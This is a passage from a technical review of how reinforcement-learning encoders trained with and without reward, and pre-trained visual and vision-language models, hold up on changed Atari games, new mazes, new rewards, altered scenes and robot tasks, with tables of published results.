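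The comparison somewhat favors people. They could learn while playing the changed game, which always came last, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. They were also beginners with plenty of room to improve. In Pong, they still lost by 12 points after the change, only three points better than the DQN agent, whose performance had collapsed. But the agents' performance collapsed regardless of how people did, and neither learning values nor learning a policy reliably prevented this.

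### Is the encoder or the policy at fault?

The two-bit game showed that a policy can fail completely even when its encoder still holds all the information the policy needs. The trade-off between general and task-specific features concerns the encoder, so failures like those above are evidence for this trade-off only if the encoder caused them.

In Pong, it is hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent fails because of its encoder or its policy. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so in normal play the height of its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learn to rely on the opponent's position and miss the ball when the opponent stops moving. The encoder may have dropped the ball's height as redundant, or it may have kept both heights while the policy used the wrong one. Maps of the pixels that influence an agent do not show which explanation is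 correct. According to Blüml and colleagues, such maps highlight the ball and both paddles in PPO agents that depend on the opponent. This is also a reason for caution about the attention maps in Kim and colleagues' Atari study.

Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents that see objects as plain shapes on an empty background, with no colour. After the switch to red, one such agent still scored 96 in Boxing, as before, and 256 instead of 259 in Breakout. The colour failures of ordinary agents therefore probably begin in the encoder, which has never had to recognise a red player. But the same agent's score fell from 33 to 0 in Freeway when the cars were stopped, and from 8,425 to 0 in Kangaroo when the enemies were removed.

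In Kangaroo, agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image also scored zero. They had the information they needed, so the failure must come from how they had learned to use it. In the original game, a mother kangaroo earns points both for punching monkeys and for reaching her child, and the agents had learned to favour punching monkeys.

Researchers could locate the fault more directly with two tests on the changed game. They could train a simple readout to predict the relevant fact, such as the ball's height, from the frozen features. They could also train a new head on the frozen encoder and see whether the agent recovers. Both tests are needed because features can encode the fact and still be poorly arranged, as in Arnold and Sha's jumping game.

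| Readout finds the relevant fact | New head recovers | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The old policy |
| Yes | No | The arrangement of the features, or too little practice |
| No | No | The encoder discarded the information |
| No | Yes | The fact was not needed, or the readout was too simple to find it |

The new head should also be compared with the usual baselines, a frozen random encoder and training from scratch. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, using the alternative modes on the original cartridges. They trained a Rainbow agent on the default mode for 200 million frames, froze its encoder and relearned the values in other modes for 10 million frames. This agent generally did better than one trained from scratch, even in Freeway modes with trucks and with faster, denser traffic. An agent with a frozen random encoder learned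 almost nothing.

So an encoder trained on one game's reward can remain useful when that game's look and speed change. The game's aim stayed the same, though, unlike in the maze.

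## Reward-free training tested on new tasks and new layouts

Wang and colleagues' maze study did not include an encoder trained without reward. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained six methods on recordings of states and actions without rewards, then tested them on a different task or map. Their 23 datasets cover two simulated navigation environments and vary in size, number of maps, and the length and quality of the recorded movement.

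No method received rewards, so the study does not compare reward-based with reward-free training. Five of the six methods learn a policy in advance. The sixth learns only how the environment responds to actions, and uses that to choose actions once it is given a task. Four of the five policies are for reaching goals, and they are trained by treating a state reached later in a recording as if it had been the goal. These four therefore learn which actions are good for a large family of tasks, so their objective is not task-agnostic even though the data has no reward labels.

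### Planning with a latent dynamics model

The method without a policy is PLDM, short for Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model. Its encoder h turns the first observation into features, and its predictor f then carries them forward using only the actions:

ẑ₀ = h(s₀), ẑₜ = f(ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted features and what the encoder outputs for the states that actually followed:

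L = Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − h(sₜ)‖².

To prevent collapse to a constant output, Sobal and colleagues add terms that require the following:

- each feature varies across the recordings in a batch;
- each feature also varies over time within a recording;
- different features are not correlated with one another;
- a small network can recover the action from the features before and after it.

The features need to vary over time because the encoder could otherwise learn features that identify a recording but never change during it, and such features are trivial to predict. The requirement to recover the action is the inverse dynamics objective from the Atari study.

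At test time, the agent receives an observation of the goal, s_g, and looks for the actions that minimise

Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − h(s_g)‖,

where the sum runs over the next H predicted steps. The planner tries many action sequences inside the model and shifts towards those with a lower cost. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and plans again. To set a different task, an engineer only has to change the cost, and the encoder and predictor stay as they are.

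### Good data favours policies, and new maps favour the planner

In the simpler environment, a dot moves through two rooms joined by a door on a 64-by-64-pixel screen. It has 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a goal in the other room. The table shows success rates after training on 3 million recorded steps. In the last column, none of the training recordings passes through the door.

| Method | What it learns | Good data | No door crossings |
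|---|---|---:|---:|
| GCBC | To copy the actions that led to a goal | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | Which goals are reachable from which states, and a policy | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | Values for each goal, and a policy | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | Values, a policy that picks subgoals and one that reaches them | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | Features whose distances count steps, and a policy for moving in any direction among them | 100.0% | 100.0% |
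| PLDM | Dynamics only | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With good data, PLDM performed worst. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it cannot take full advantage of well-chosen movements because it learns only the dynamics. When no recording crossed the door, the four goal-reaching policies failed because they had never trained on a goal in the other room, while PLDM kept some of its ability and HILP lost none. HILP and PLDM also performed best with recordings of random movement, in which the dot stays close to where it started. PLDM needed the least data, succeeding in almost half the trials after a few thousand steps.

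In PointMaze tests by Sobal and colleagues, only PLDM worked on new maps. The agent in PointMaze has momentum, and each maze is a 4-by-4 grid of walls and open cells. Every training set held a million steps of random movement, spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, and the test used 40 other mazes. PLDM reached goals in these even after training on only five mazes, while the other methods failed. Every method except PLDM got worse as more cells in the test maze differed from the nearest training maze. On a single fixed maze, all six methods succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials, so the change of map caused the failures.

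PLDM, the most general method, ranked last under familiar conditions and first under unfamiliar ones, but these rankings come from different environments, so they do not clearly show a trade-off. In PointMaze, where PLDM was robust, it also succeeded 99% of the time on the familiar maze.

A likely reason for the robustness is that dynamics are local. Whether a step succeeds depends on the walls next to the agent, whereas the best direction towards a distant goal can change when a wall moves anywhere along the route. PLDM's network for PointMaze suits local dynamics because it arranges its features as a 26-by-26 map and predicts with convolutions, which apply the same rule at every position. The other methods ran on their own published code, so differences in network design may explain part of the gap. The robustness also requires more computing time. In the two-room task, PLDM needed 13.4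 seconds per trial, compared with 0.12 for GCIQL.

For the new task, the agent had to escape a pursuer in the two rooms. Sobal and colleagues tested models trained on the good data, without further training. They reversed the sign of PLDM's cost, so the planner searched for actions leading as far as possible from the pursuer's features, and they reversed the direction that HILP's policy follows. PLDM was more successful than HILP at escaping and stayed farther from the pursuer, although HILP had been perfect at reaching goals. The goal-reaching policies could not be tested on this task because they accept only a state to reach.

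Avoiding a state is the exact opposite of reaching it and requires the same information. Likewise, in the two-bit game, every encoder that suited Task A also suited its reverse, A′. The pursuit therefore shows how easily each method can switch goals, but not whether its features contain the information an unrelated task would need.

### Splitting value into features and reward weights

Successor features offer a way to switch tasks without searching through action sequences. Suppose the reward in a state is a weighted sum of features, r(s) = ψ(s) · w. The value of an action under a policy π then splits into two factors:

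Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ ψ(sₜ₊₁)] · w = F(s, a) · w.

The successor features F(s, a) are a vector of the discounted total of each feature that the agent will encounter if it takes action a in state s and then follows π. F depends on the environment and the policy, and the task affects the value only through w. For example, if the agent's discounted visits total 5 for the kitchen and 2 for the hall, and the reward per visit is 3 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall, the value is 5 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 13.

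The formula gives the value of a known policy, but a new reward usually requires a new policy. Methods built on successor features therefore train a family of policies in advance, each meant to be the best for one choice of w. When given a task, the agent gets a sample of states with their rewards, finds w by linear regression, and uses the matching policy. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) describes most methods that train without rewards for arbitrary later tasks in these terms.

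The approach can fail when no weighted sum of the features reproduces the reward. For example, the only feature might be 1 on the four squares of a kitchen and 0 elsewhere. If one kitchen square gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, regression gives the feature a weight of 0.25. The agent then goes to the kitchen, but its estimated reward is the same on all four squares. If two squares give 1 and the other two −1, the weight is 0, so every policy has the same estimated return. The features ψ, whether designed or learned, therefore determine which rewards the agent can represent, even though training uses no reward.

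Forward-backward representations choose the features by how well they describe where the agent will go. Let M(s⁺ | s, a) be the discounted number of future visits to state s⁺ under the policy for w. The method approximates it as

M(s⁺ | s, a) ≈ [F(s, a, w) · B(s⁺)] ρ(s⁺),

where ρ(s⁺) is the frequency of s⁺ in the data. The forward vector F describes where the agent is heading, and the backward vector B describes the state where it arrives. Multiplying by the reward and adding up over all states gives

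Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, w) · E[B(s⁺) r(s⁺)],

so the reward-weighted average of B serves as w.

If the approximation were exact and each policy were the best for its w, the method would find the best policy for any reward. Any part of the reward that B could not express would then add nothing to any policy's value. But an exact fit can require vectors with as many entries as there are states, and Bagatella and colleagues use vectors with 50. Le Lan and colleagues found the same limit for linear heads, and it applies whether or not the training data contained rewards.

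### TD-JEPA on new rewards

TD-JEPA uses separate encoders for acting and for describing tasks. The state encoder φ supplies what the agent needs to control its body, and the task encoder ψ supplies the features that rewards are made of. A predictor T estimates the successor features of ψ from φ, and training pushes it towards

T(φ(s), a, w) = ψ(s′) + γ T(φ(s′), a′, w),

where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action that the policy for w would take there. This is the Q-learning update with a vector of features in place of the reward. It works with recordings of single steps, whoever produced them.

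Bagatella and colleagues tested the agents on 65 tasks without further training. In the DeepMind Control Suite, tasks for the same simulated body differ in what is rewarded, such as walking, running or flipping. In OGBench, the agents have to reach goals in mazes and move objects with a robot arm. The table gives average returns out of 1,000 for the Control Suite and success rates for OGBench. The two BYOL methods train the encoder to predict its own future output, either one step ahead or over many steps of the recorded behaviour.

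| Method | Control Suite, images | Control Suite, body state | OGBench, images | OGBench, body state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HILP | 391 | 620 | 32.6% | 38.0% |
| Forward-backward | 456 | 648 | 39.9% | 39.0% |
| BYOL, one step | 514 | 619 | 40.3% | 26.4% |
| BYOL, many steps | 582 | 645 | 41.6% | 30.4% |
| TD-JEPA | 629 | 661 | 41.3% | 38.0% |

TD-JEPA clearly leads only on the Control Suite with image inputs. Among the three methods that predict features, though, one-step prediction is the most task-agnostic and scores lowest in every column. TD-JEPA makes up its own rewards and predicts where good policies for them would lead, so its objective depends on which actions are good. The number and variety of these made-up rewards may matter more than the lack of rewards in the data, much as a varied set of value functions produced the best features in Bellemare and colleagues' grid of rooms.

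These tests change only the reward, but they do not include an agent pre-trained on one of the rewards and moved to another, so they cannot show that reward-based training would have transferred worse. For each domain, the researchers also report the best of several settings, which they chose using scores on the test tasks. In OGBench, the policies were also trained with a loss for imitating the recorded behaviour.

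Bagatella and colleagues also trained the pre-trained agents on a difficult task in each Control Suite domain, using images as input. These agents needed far less data than agents trained from scratch. When the researchers kept only the pre-trained encoders and reset everything else, the agents lost their initial advantage but still learned faster than agents trained from scratch, so the features themselves had a positive transfer gain.

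Agents often learned quickly with frozen features, and in one large OGBench maze, frozen features did better than features that could adapt. In the Control Suite, however, freezing hurt performance. Most of that disadvantage went away when the researchers froze only the convolutional layers, which process the image first. Arnold and Sha had found the same division between convolutional and later layers in encoders trained with reward, so reward-free training does not seem to remove the need to adapt the later layers.

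### When accurate prediction gives poor plans

PLDM's planner assumes that features that predict well are also good for choosing actions. Several 2026 studies, including *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, found cases where this is false. Much of this work examines LeWorldModel (LeWM), a reward-free model similar to PLDM. LeWM predicts the next features from images and actions, and prevents collapse with a single term that pushes the features towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Its planner searches for the actions whose predicted final features are closest to the goal's.

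Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared LeWM with two models that also learn from reward. They measured how well the features each model predicted several steps ahead matched those its encoder computed from the real outcome. In CartPole swing-up, where the agent must swing a hanging pole upright by moving a cart, LeWM's match after ten steps was 96.7% when it learned from images, compared with 29.6% for TD-MPC2, which trains its dynamics together with reward, value and policy heads. Yet TD-MPC2 solved the task and LeWM did not. LeWM earned a return of 151 from images, compared with 757 when it received the true positions and speeds instead.

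TD-MPC2's heads had compensated for its faulty dynamics. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the heads and planned with the dynamics alone, the return fell sharply in the image versions of CartPole and Pendulum. Versions with accurate dynamics lost little. An engineer who moved such an agent to a new task would have to replace these heads, so the experiment suggests that some reward-trained world models would transfer little. However, the experiment kept the original task, so it did not measure transfer. Training on more tasks did not reliably help either. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, accuracy and return were unrelated (rank correlation −0.11). This is compatible with the theorem that general agents contain world models, because the theorem allows the knowledge to be anywhere in the policy.

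LeWM failed for at least two reasons. First, its features represented speeds poorly. Supplying the true speeds raised the ten-step match to 99.6%, but it raised the return only to 178, because swinging the pole up requires planning further ahead than the model can predict accurately. Second, LeWM was sensitive to how its input was arranged. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with the true state, scrambled by a network that loses no information, LeWM still solved the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two.

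*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) states as a proposition that features sufficient for prediction need not be sufficient for control. This is compatible with Rakelly and colleagues' proof that forward information suffices for every reward, because their result concerns an encoder that keeps everything predictable about the future, and it shows only that the right values are recoverable from the features. LeWM's loss measures how well the model predicts its own features, and those features may omit some of this information. Its planner then compares raw distances, with no trained head to pick out the features that matter. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) adds that the planner's cost can be hard to minimise even when predictions are accurate and features are varied.

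*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared planning with predicted features and planning with predicted inputs in a simple environment with a moving point. Planning with predicted features held up better as the observations became noisier and the goals more distant, and the difference was largest when the agent needed 25 steps.

### Repairs to reward-free models

One diagnosis is that different actions change the features in ways that are hard to tell apart. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recover the action from successive features. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the network's error predicted how models ranked by planning success much better than the models' own prediction loss did (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.50). Adding action recovery to LeWM's training more than halved the network's error and raised success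 by ten points.

Chen and colleagues gained only four points when they applied the same loss to predicted features instead of real ones. The predictor receives the action as input, so it can encode the action in its output in a way that real outcomes do not. In a two-room task, success rose by five points although the error in recovering actions hardly changed, so action recovery does not explain every gain. The loss adds very little information about decisions because it uses the recorded actions without any measure of whether they were good. PLDM had included a similar term from the start.

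Distance between features can also mislead the planner, because two points on either side of a wall may have similar features but be many steps apart. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM to predict several steps ahead and added a classifier that estimates whether one state is reachable from another within h steps. They labelled a pair of states reachable if a recording went from the first to the second within that limit.

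On Wall, a navigation task with an obstacle, the success rate rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. Multi-step prediction alone raised it to 69.6%, the classifier's training signal alone to 60.0%, and the two together to 74.8%. The rest of the gain came when the planner also used the classifier to score its plans.

Of the proposed repairs, the classifier restores the most information about decisions. It estimates whether the agent can reach a goal in time, which is close to a value function for reaching goals, even though the data contain no rewards. Like learned values, it has the weakness of depending on the recorded behaviour. If none of the recordings include the short route, the classifier may learn that the goal is out of reach.

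The term that prevents collapse can also harm the features. It pushes them towards a Gaussian, which sets their overall spread but not which states end up close together. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, *ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) used each state's distance from the training data to predict which plans would fail. Distances in one of the encoder's earlier layers predicted failure fairly well, scoring 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distances in the features that the planner used scored 0.44.

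Fang and colleagues replaced the Gaussian term with another version and added a loss that copies the relative distances from the earlier layer. The score rose to 0.75. The added loss uses no actions, rewards or goals, so the repair remains task-agnostic. In the two-room task, either change alone gave most of the improvement. The table shows planning success before and after each repair. The studies used different trials, so scores should be compared only within a row.

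| Repair to LeWM | Source of the added signal | Two rooms | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chen and colleagues | Recorded actions | 87% → 92% | 96% → 100% | 74% → 84% |
| Li and colleagues | Number of steps between recorded states | 89% → 98% | 91% → 91% | 73% → 76% |
| Fang and colleagues | Distances in an earlier layer | 58% → 74% | 45% → 51% | 48% → 51% |

Fang and colleagues also split their trials in half by how unfamiliar the states were. On the less familiar half of the two-room trials, their repair raised success from 41% to 61%. These trials came from the same task and recordings as the rest, so they are a much milder test than a new maze.

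In the same trials, PLDM performed better in simple navigation than on Push-T. In the two rooms, a retrained PLDM succeeded in 86% of familiar and 72% of unfamiliar trials, compared with 75% and 41% for unrepaired LeWM. On Push-T, PLDM came last of five models, with 29% and 24%. On Cube, results that Li and colleagues collected put PLDM at 65% and GCBC, which copies the actions that led to a goal, at 84%. Sobal and colleagues had warned that their findings might not carry over from navigation to physical robots.

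## Visual encoders trained on data from outside the task

PLDM and LeWM learn without rewards, but they still train on recordings of the environment in which the agent will act. An encoder trained on photographs or internet video uses none of the task's images, actions or rewards, so it is the most task-agnostic option. It is also convenient, because anyone can download one and use it for many tasks. The alternative is to train an encoder from scratch on the task, where the reward helps to shape it. Studies comparing the two have produced conflicting results about which works better when the scene changes.

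### Attaching an encoder to an agent

A model-free agent learns values or a policy without a model of how the environment responds. In *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022) gave such an agent a ResNet-18 trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. Their method, PIE-G, freezes the network's weights and uses it to encode each of the last three frames separately. It takes features from the second of the network's four blocks, where outlines are still visible, and passes them through one trainable layer to produce the representation. DrQ-v2, an existing method for control from images, then learns Q-values and a policy from that representation.

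A model-based agent also has to predict its features. In DreamerV3, a widely used method of this kind, the encoder combines the current image with a memory of earlier steps to produce a state z. A dynamics network guesses z from the memory alone. Training minimises

L = L_reward + L_continue + L_reconstruction + L_dynamics.

The first two terms measure errors in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. The third measures how well a decoder reconstructs the observation, and the fourth measures how far the dynamics network's prediction is from the encoder's z. The policy then trains on sequences that the model generates, so it depends on predicted rewards. An encoder trained from scratch learns from all four terms, including the reward term.

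In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) fed DreamerV3 the output of a frozen encoder instead of the image. A trained linear layer mapped this output to z, and the decoder reconstructed the pre-trained features instead of the pixels. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) replaced only DreamerV3's convolutional network and kept a decoder that reconstructs the image.

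### Results of the three comparisons

Yuan and colleagues trained agents on Control Suite tasks with a plain background and tested them, without further training, in front of moving videos. In the hard version, the video also replaces the ground. The table shows their published returns averaged over six tasks, each with a maximum of 1,000. Like PIE-G, SVEA uses strong augmentation, blending unrelated pictures into the training images, but it trains its encoder from scratch.

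| Method | Encoder | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DrQ-v2 | From scratch, images shifted by a few pixels | 329 | 76 |
| SVEA | From scratch, strong augmentation | 748 | 408 |
| PIE-G | Frozen ImageNet features, strong augmentation | 744 | 593 |

PIE-G and SVEA tie on the easy videos, and PIE-G leads clearly on the hard ones. Training the encoder on photographs may not account for all of that lead, because SVEA builds on a different learning algorithm. PIE-G's encoder also adjusts a little to the new scene because, although its weights are frozen, it keeps updating the averages it uses to rescale features, even during the test.

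Schneider and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested twelve frozen public encoders in DreamerV3, and some of them in TD-MPC2, on up to ten tasks from three simulators. The scenes varied during training, for example in background colour and the size of the simulated body, and the researchers held back 20% of the variations for testing. In most cases, agents that trained an encoder from scratch learned at least as fast as those with pre-trained encoders. They usually also did better on the held-back variations, although they saw smaller images.

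The difference between photographs and simulated scenes cannot fully explain this result, because encoders that Schneider and colleagues pre-trained to reconstruct images from the test tasks themselves also did worse than training from scratch. Reward seems to have been harder to predict than the dynamics. On a pendulum task, returns on the held-back variations correlated across encoders at −0.66 with errors in predicting reward, but only at −0.22 with errors in predicting the dynamics. The general features supported predictions of motion about as well as features learned from scratch, but they separated high-reward states from low-reward ones less clearly.

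Jones and colleagues also used DreamerV3 but made the test harder. They used the visual encoders DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and CLIP, trained to match 400 million images with their captions. In one task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist picks household objects off a table. The easy test has new objects in new positions, and the hard test also replaces the light wooden table with a darker one. In the other task, an agent trained to drive a car in bright, mostly clear weather is tested in fog, rain and darkness.

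On the easy table test, agents lost only 4.7% of their return on average, and the from-scratch agent beat those with pre-trained encoders, as in Schneider and colleagues' study. On the harder tests, the agents with pre-trained encoders beat the from-scratch agent. The table below shows how much of its return under familiar conditions each agent lost, with returns scaled so that random play scores zero.

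| Change | From scratch | Most robust DINOv2 agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Darker table | 106% | 28% (partly tuned) |
| Milder weather change | 79% | 6% (frozen) |
| Severe weather change | 87% | 33% (frozen) |

A loss above 100% means the agent did worse than random play. With the new table, the robot trained from scratch tended to turn its camera away from the table altogether.

### Sources of the disagreement

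| | Yuan and colleagues | Schneider and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model-free | Model-based | Model-based |
| Pre-trained encoder | Mainly frozen | Frozen | Frozen, partly tuned or fully tuned |
| Scenes in training | Fixed, with other pictures blended in | Varied colours, sizes and objects | Varied objects, but one table; mostly clear weather |
| Change at test | New colours and moving backgrounds | New values of what had already varied | The same, then a new table; fog, rain and night |
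| From-scratch baseline | With weak and with strong augmentation | Standard encoder, trained on varied scenes | Standard encoder, no strong augmentation |
| Better under the change | Pre-trained, if the change is large | From scratch, mostly | Pre-trained, if the change is of a new kind |

The kind of change between training and testing explains most of the disagreement. Training an encoder from scratch against many background colours encourages it to ignore colour, so one more colour is a mild test. In Jones and colleagues' study, the table never changed during training, so the from-scratch encoder could rely on its texture without hurting its training performance. The easy and hard table tests used the same trained agents, and adding a new texture was enough to reverse their ranking. This also rules out the explanation that pre-trained encoders simply do not suit model-based agents.

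The choice of baseline matters nearly as much, because augmentation can add the variation that a fixed scene lacks. In PIE-G's hard video test, SVEA closes about two thirds of the gap between DrQ-v2 and PIE-G without pre-training. Hansen and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained agents by behaviour cloning and tested them on similar changes. With random colours, a from-scratch network trained on recoloured images had a normalised return of 53.1, compared with 37.2 for the best of three frozen encoders. With video backgrounds, a network trained on blended images scored 46.6, while the best frozen encoder scored 9.2.

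Jones and colleagues had no baseline of this kind. Their results show that pre-training on photographs protects an agent from changes absent from its own training, but not that it does so better than augmentation. However, engineers can only augment for changes they anticipate, and a large photograph collection may cover changes they did not.

### Frozen, partly tuned and fully tuned encoders

Tuning a general encoder on a task makes it more task-specific, so varying the amount of tuning tests the trade-off while keeping the original pre-training the same. Jones and colleagues compared three versions of each encoder: frozen, tuned only in the last quarter of its layers, and fully tuned. On the familiar table, more tuning gave higher returns. On the darker table, the fully tuned versions failed, as the from-scratch agent did, while the frozen and partly tuned versions kept much of their performance.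 In the driving task, the fully tuned versions coped with the milder weather change but failed under the severe one.

Forgetting is the likely cause. After training, Jones and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could still recognise ImageNet photographs from each encoder's features. This accuracy correlated with returns under the hardest change at 0.92 in the driving task and 0.86 in the table task. Returns under familiar conditions did not predict robustness, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.50. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only a handful of encoder versions and three training runs of each.

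In three of four comparisons, the partly tuned version did better than the frozen one under the hardest change, although it had forgotten more. Some adaptation to the task apparently helped more than the forgetting hurt. Frozen CLIP drove poorly even in good weather, so it had little performance to preserve. Its poor driving may be because its features summarise a whole image and contain little information about where things are.

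Model-free agents show a similar pattern when the environment's appearance changes. Yuan and colleagues found that fully tuning PIE-G's encoder slowed learning and lowered the agent's return on hard videos from 600 to 455 in Walker Walk and from 852 to 771 in Walker Stand.

When the scene stays the same, tuning can improve an encoder if the training images are randomly shifted. Hansen and colleagues tuned encoders on demonstrations for a simulated robot hand. The success rate of R3M, in its original version trained on videos of people, fell from 64.0% to 55.5% with plain images but rose to 80.5% with shifted ones. A network trained from scratch on shifted images reached 63.1%. MVP, a transformer encoder, got worse either way, falling from 44.0% to 18.7% with plain images and to 31.1% with shifted ones. Much larger robot models also drift away from their pre-trained features when tuned.

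### Limits of photographs as training data

"Task-agnostic" describes the training objective, but the choice of images still favours some features over others. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, give an example from Atari. They trained a ResNet-18 on about 130,000 ImageNet photographs with a contrastive loss like CURL's. Their method, APE, divides each batch among several mixes of distortions, such as blurring and recolouring. After each pass through the data, it sets the share of mix i to

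pᵢ = exp(α(1 − accᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(α(1 − accⱼ)),

where accᵢ is the network's matching accuracy on that mix and α is a constant. The network therefore practises most on the distortions it handles worst. Zhang and colleagues then froze the first three blocks and tuned the last one together with DreamerV3's world model.

On three Control Suite tasks, APE averaged 837 after 100,000 steps, compared with 459 for ordinary DreamerV3. This is a large gain in learning speed, which neither Schneider and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues had found. Partial tuning alone is unlikely to explain it, since Jones and colleagues tried that too. The advantage shrank with more training. After a million steps, APE averaged 828 over 16 tasks and DreamerV3 averaged 803, and Finger Spin alone accounted for 94% of the difference.

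APE matched or beat DreamerV3 on four Atari games but did slightly worse in Boxing, where two fighters share the screen. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards single objects, so the agent tends to overlook its opponent. Maps of where the features respond suggest that a randomly initialised network of the same design adapted better to the game. Such maps are weak evidence of what an agent uses, and nobody has tested the explanation by pre-training on pictures with many objects. Still, Boxing looks like a small case of negative transfer from an encoder never trained on a control task.

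Pre-training can also hurt more severely. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compared a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, with a ResNet of about the same size on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks.

| Network and source of pre-training | Pre-trained start | Random start |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vision transformer, DINOv2 | 97.0% | 78.1% |
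| ResNet-34, ImageNet classification | 74.5% | 82.1% |

On one group of tasks, the pre-trained ResNet succeeded in 37.0% of trials and the randomly initialized one in 72.8%. The policies identified the correct task but lacked the visual detail to carry it out. The two pre-trained networks differ in architecture, data and objective, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the loss. The Atari study by Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same recordings to train networks with every objective.

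General features may also need task-specific information to become robust. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour cloning on robots and found that pre-trained features failed after even minor changes to the scene. Adding a module that learns which local features matter for the task improved performance and made the agent more robust.

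### Changes beyond appearance

A new background or a darker table changes what the agent observes but not the dynamics or the reward. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight methods, including PIE-G, on changes like these and on others that go further. PIE-G did well with new appearances and lighting in indoor navigation and with a simulated robot hand. But every method performed poorly when trained to drive on highways and tested on narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts, and none coped with a switch to a different robot arm.

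These failures do not show that ImageNet features are useless on a roundabout, because the agents were not trained there. A policy trained only on highways may not have learned to turn, however good its encoder is. Training a new head on the frozen features would show whether the encoder caused the failures.

The studies offer some evidence about new tasks, since every task was new to the encoders trained on photographs. With a new head for each task, an agent using the same frozen encoder could learn to walk, spin an object or open a drawer. However, none of the studies compared these encoders with one trained on the reward of a different control task, which is needed to test the trade-off. Jones and colleagues' driving encoders would suit such a test. An experimenter could keep the roads and weather the same, reward the car for something new, such as following another vehicle, and train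 a new head on the frozen, partly tuned and fully tuned encoders. If the fully tuned encoder did worst, the cause would be its specialisation in the old reward or the old driving behaviour, since the scene would look the same.

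## Large pre-trained models before and after training on narrow tasks

In Jones and colleagues' driving task, the encoders that adapted most fully to good weather failed in the worst weather. Robotics engineers now adapt much larger networks in a similar way. They take a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from images and text, and train it on recordings of robots until it outputs actions and becomes a vision-language-action model (VLA). Researchers can test the same network before and after the robot training, so the original VLM is a natural baseline for the strong claim.

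### How an action loss changes general features

Many of these studies use OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights that starts from a VLM called PrismaticVLM. OpenVLA divides each part of an action, such as the gripper's sideways movement, into small ranges and represents each range with a rarely used text token. Behaviour cloning then trains the network to predict the tokens of the recorded action, one after another, from the image and the instruction. This training updates both the language layers and the image encoder to make the recorded action more probable.

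In the two-bit game, training on task A gave the encoder no signal to learn colour. Similarly, the action loss gives a VLM no signal to keep its ability to tell a traffic sign from a weather symbol, so an update that improves grasping can overwrite that ability.

Adding new modules can do further damage. Many VLAs produce smooth movements with an action expert, a smaller network attached to the VLM. The expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients are a poor guide to how the VLM should change. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that training the two together in the simplest way slowed learning and made robots worse at following instructions. In one example, a robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of trash instead.

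### What OpenVLA loses relative to its base model

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) looked for this damage in three ways. They first mapped which parts of an image the middle layers attend to when an instruction names an object. The attention of Qwen2.5-VL, a strong VLM, focused on the object, while OpenVLA's spread to the background and other objects. OpenVLA was not built from Qwen2.5-VL, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of robot training.

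Kachaev and colleagues next compared OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM. They showed each model photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether the object was in the photograph, and recorded the features for the object's name. In a two-dimensional plot, the three classes formed separate clusters for PrismaticVLM but overlapped heavily for OpenVLA. Such plots can distort distances, so the overlap suggests that OpenVLA separates the classes less well but doesn't measure the difference.

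Their third test, VL-Think, is quantitative. In a simulated scene, a carrot lies where the robot arm can always grasp it, near several boards with pictures on them. The instruction names a concept, such as a yield sign or an odd number, and the robot has to put the carrot on the matching board. A VLM is given the same scene and has to identify whether the matching board is there and, if so, whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right.

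| Concept on the board | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Arrow direction | 47% | 26% |
| Weather symbol | 62% | 32% |
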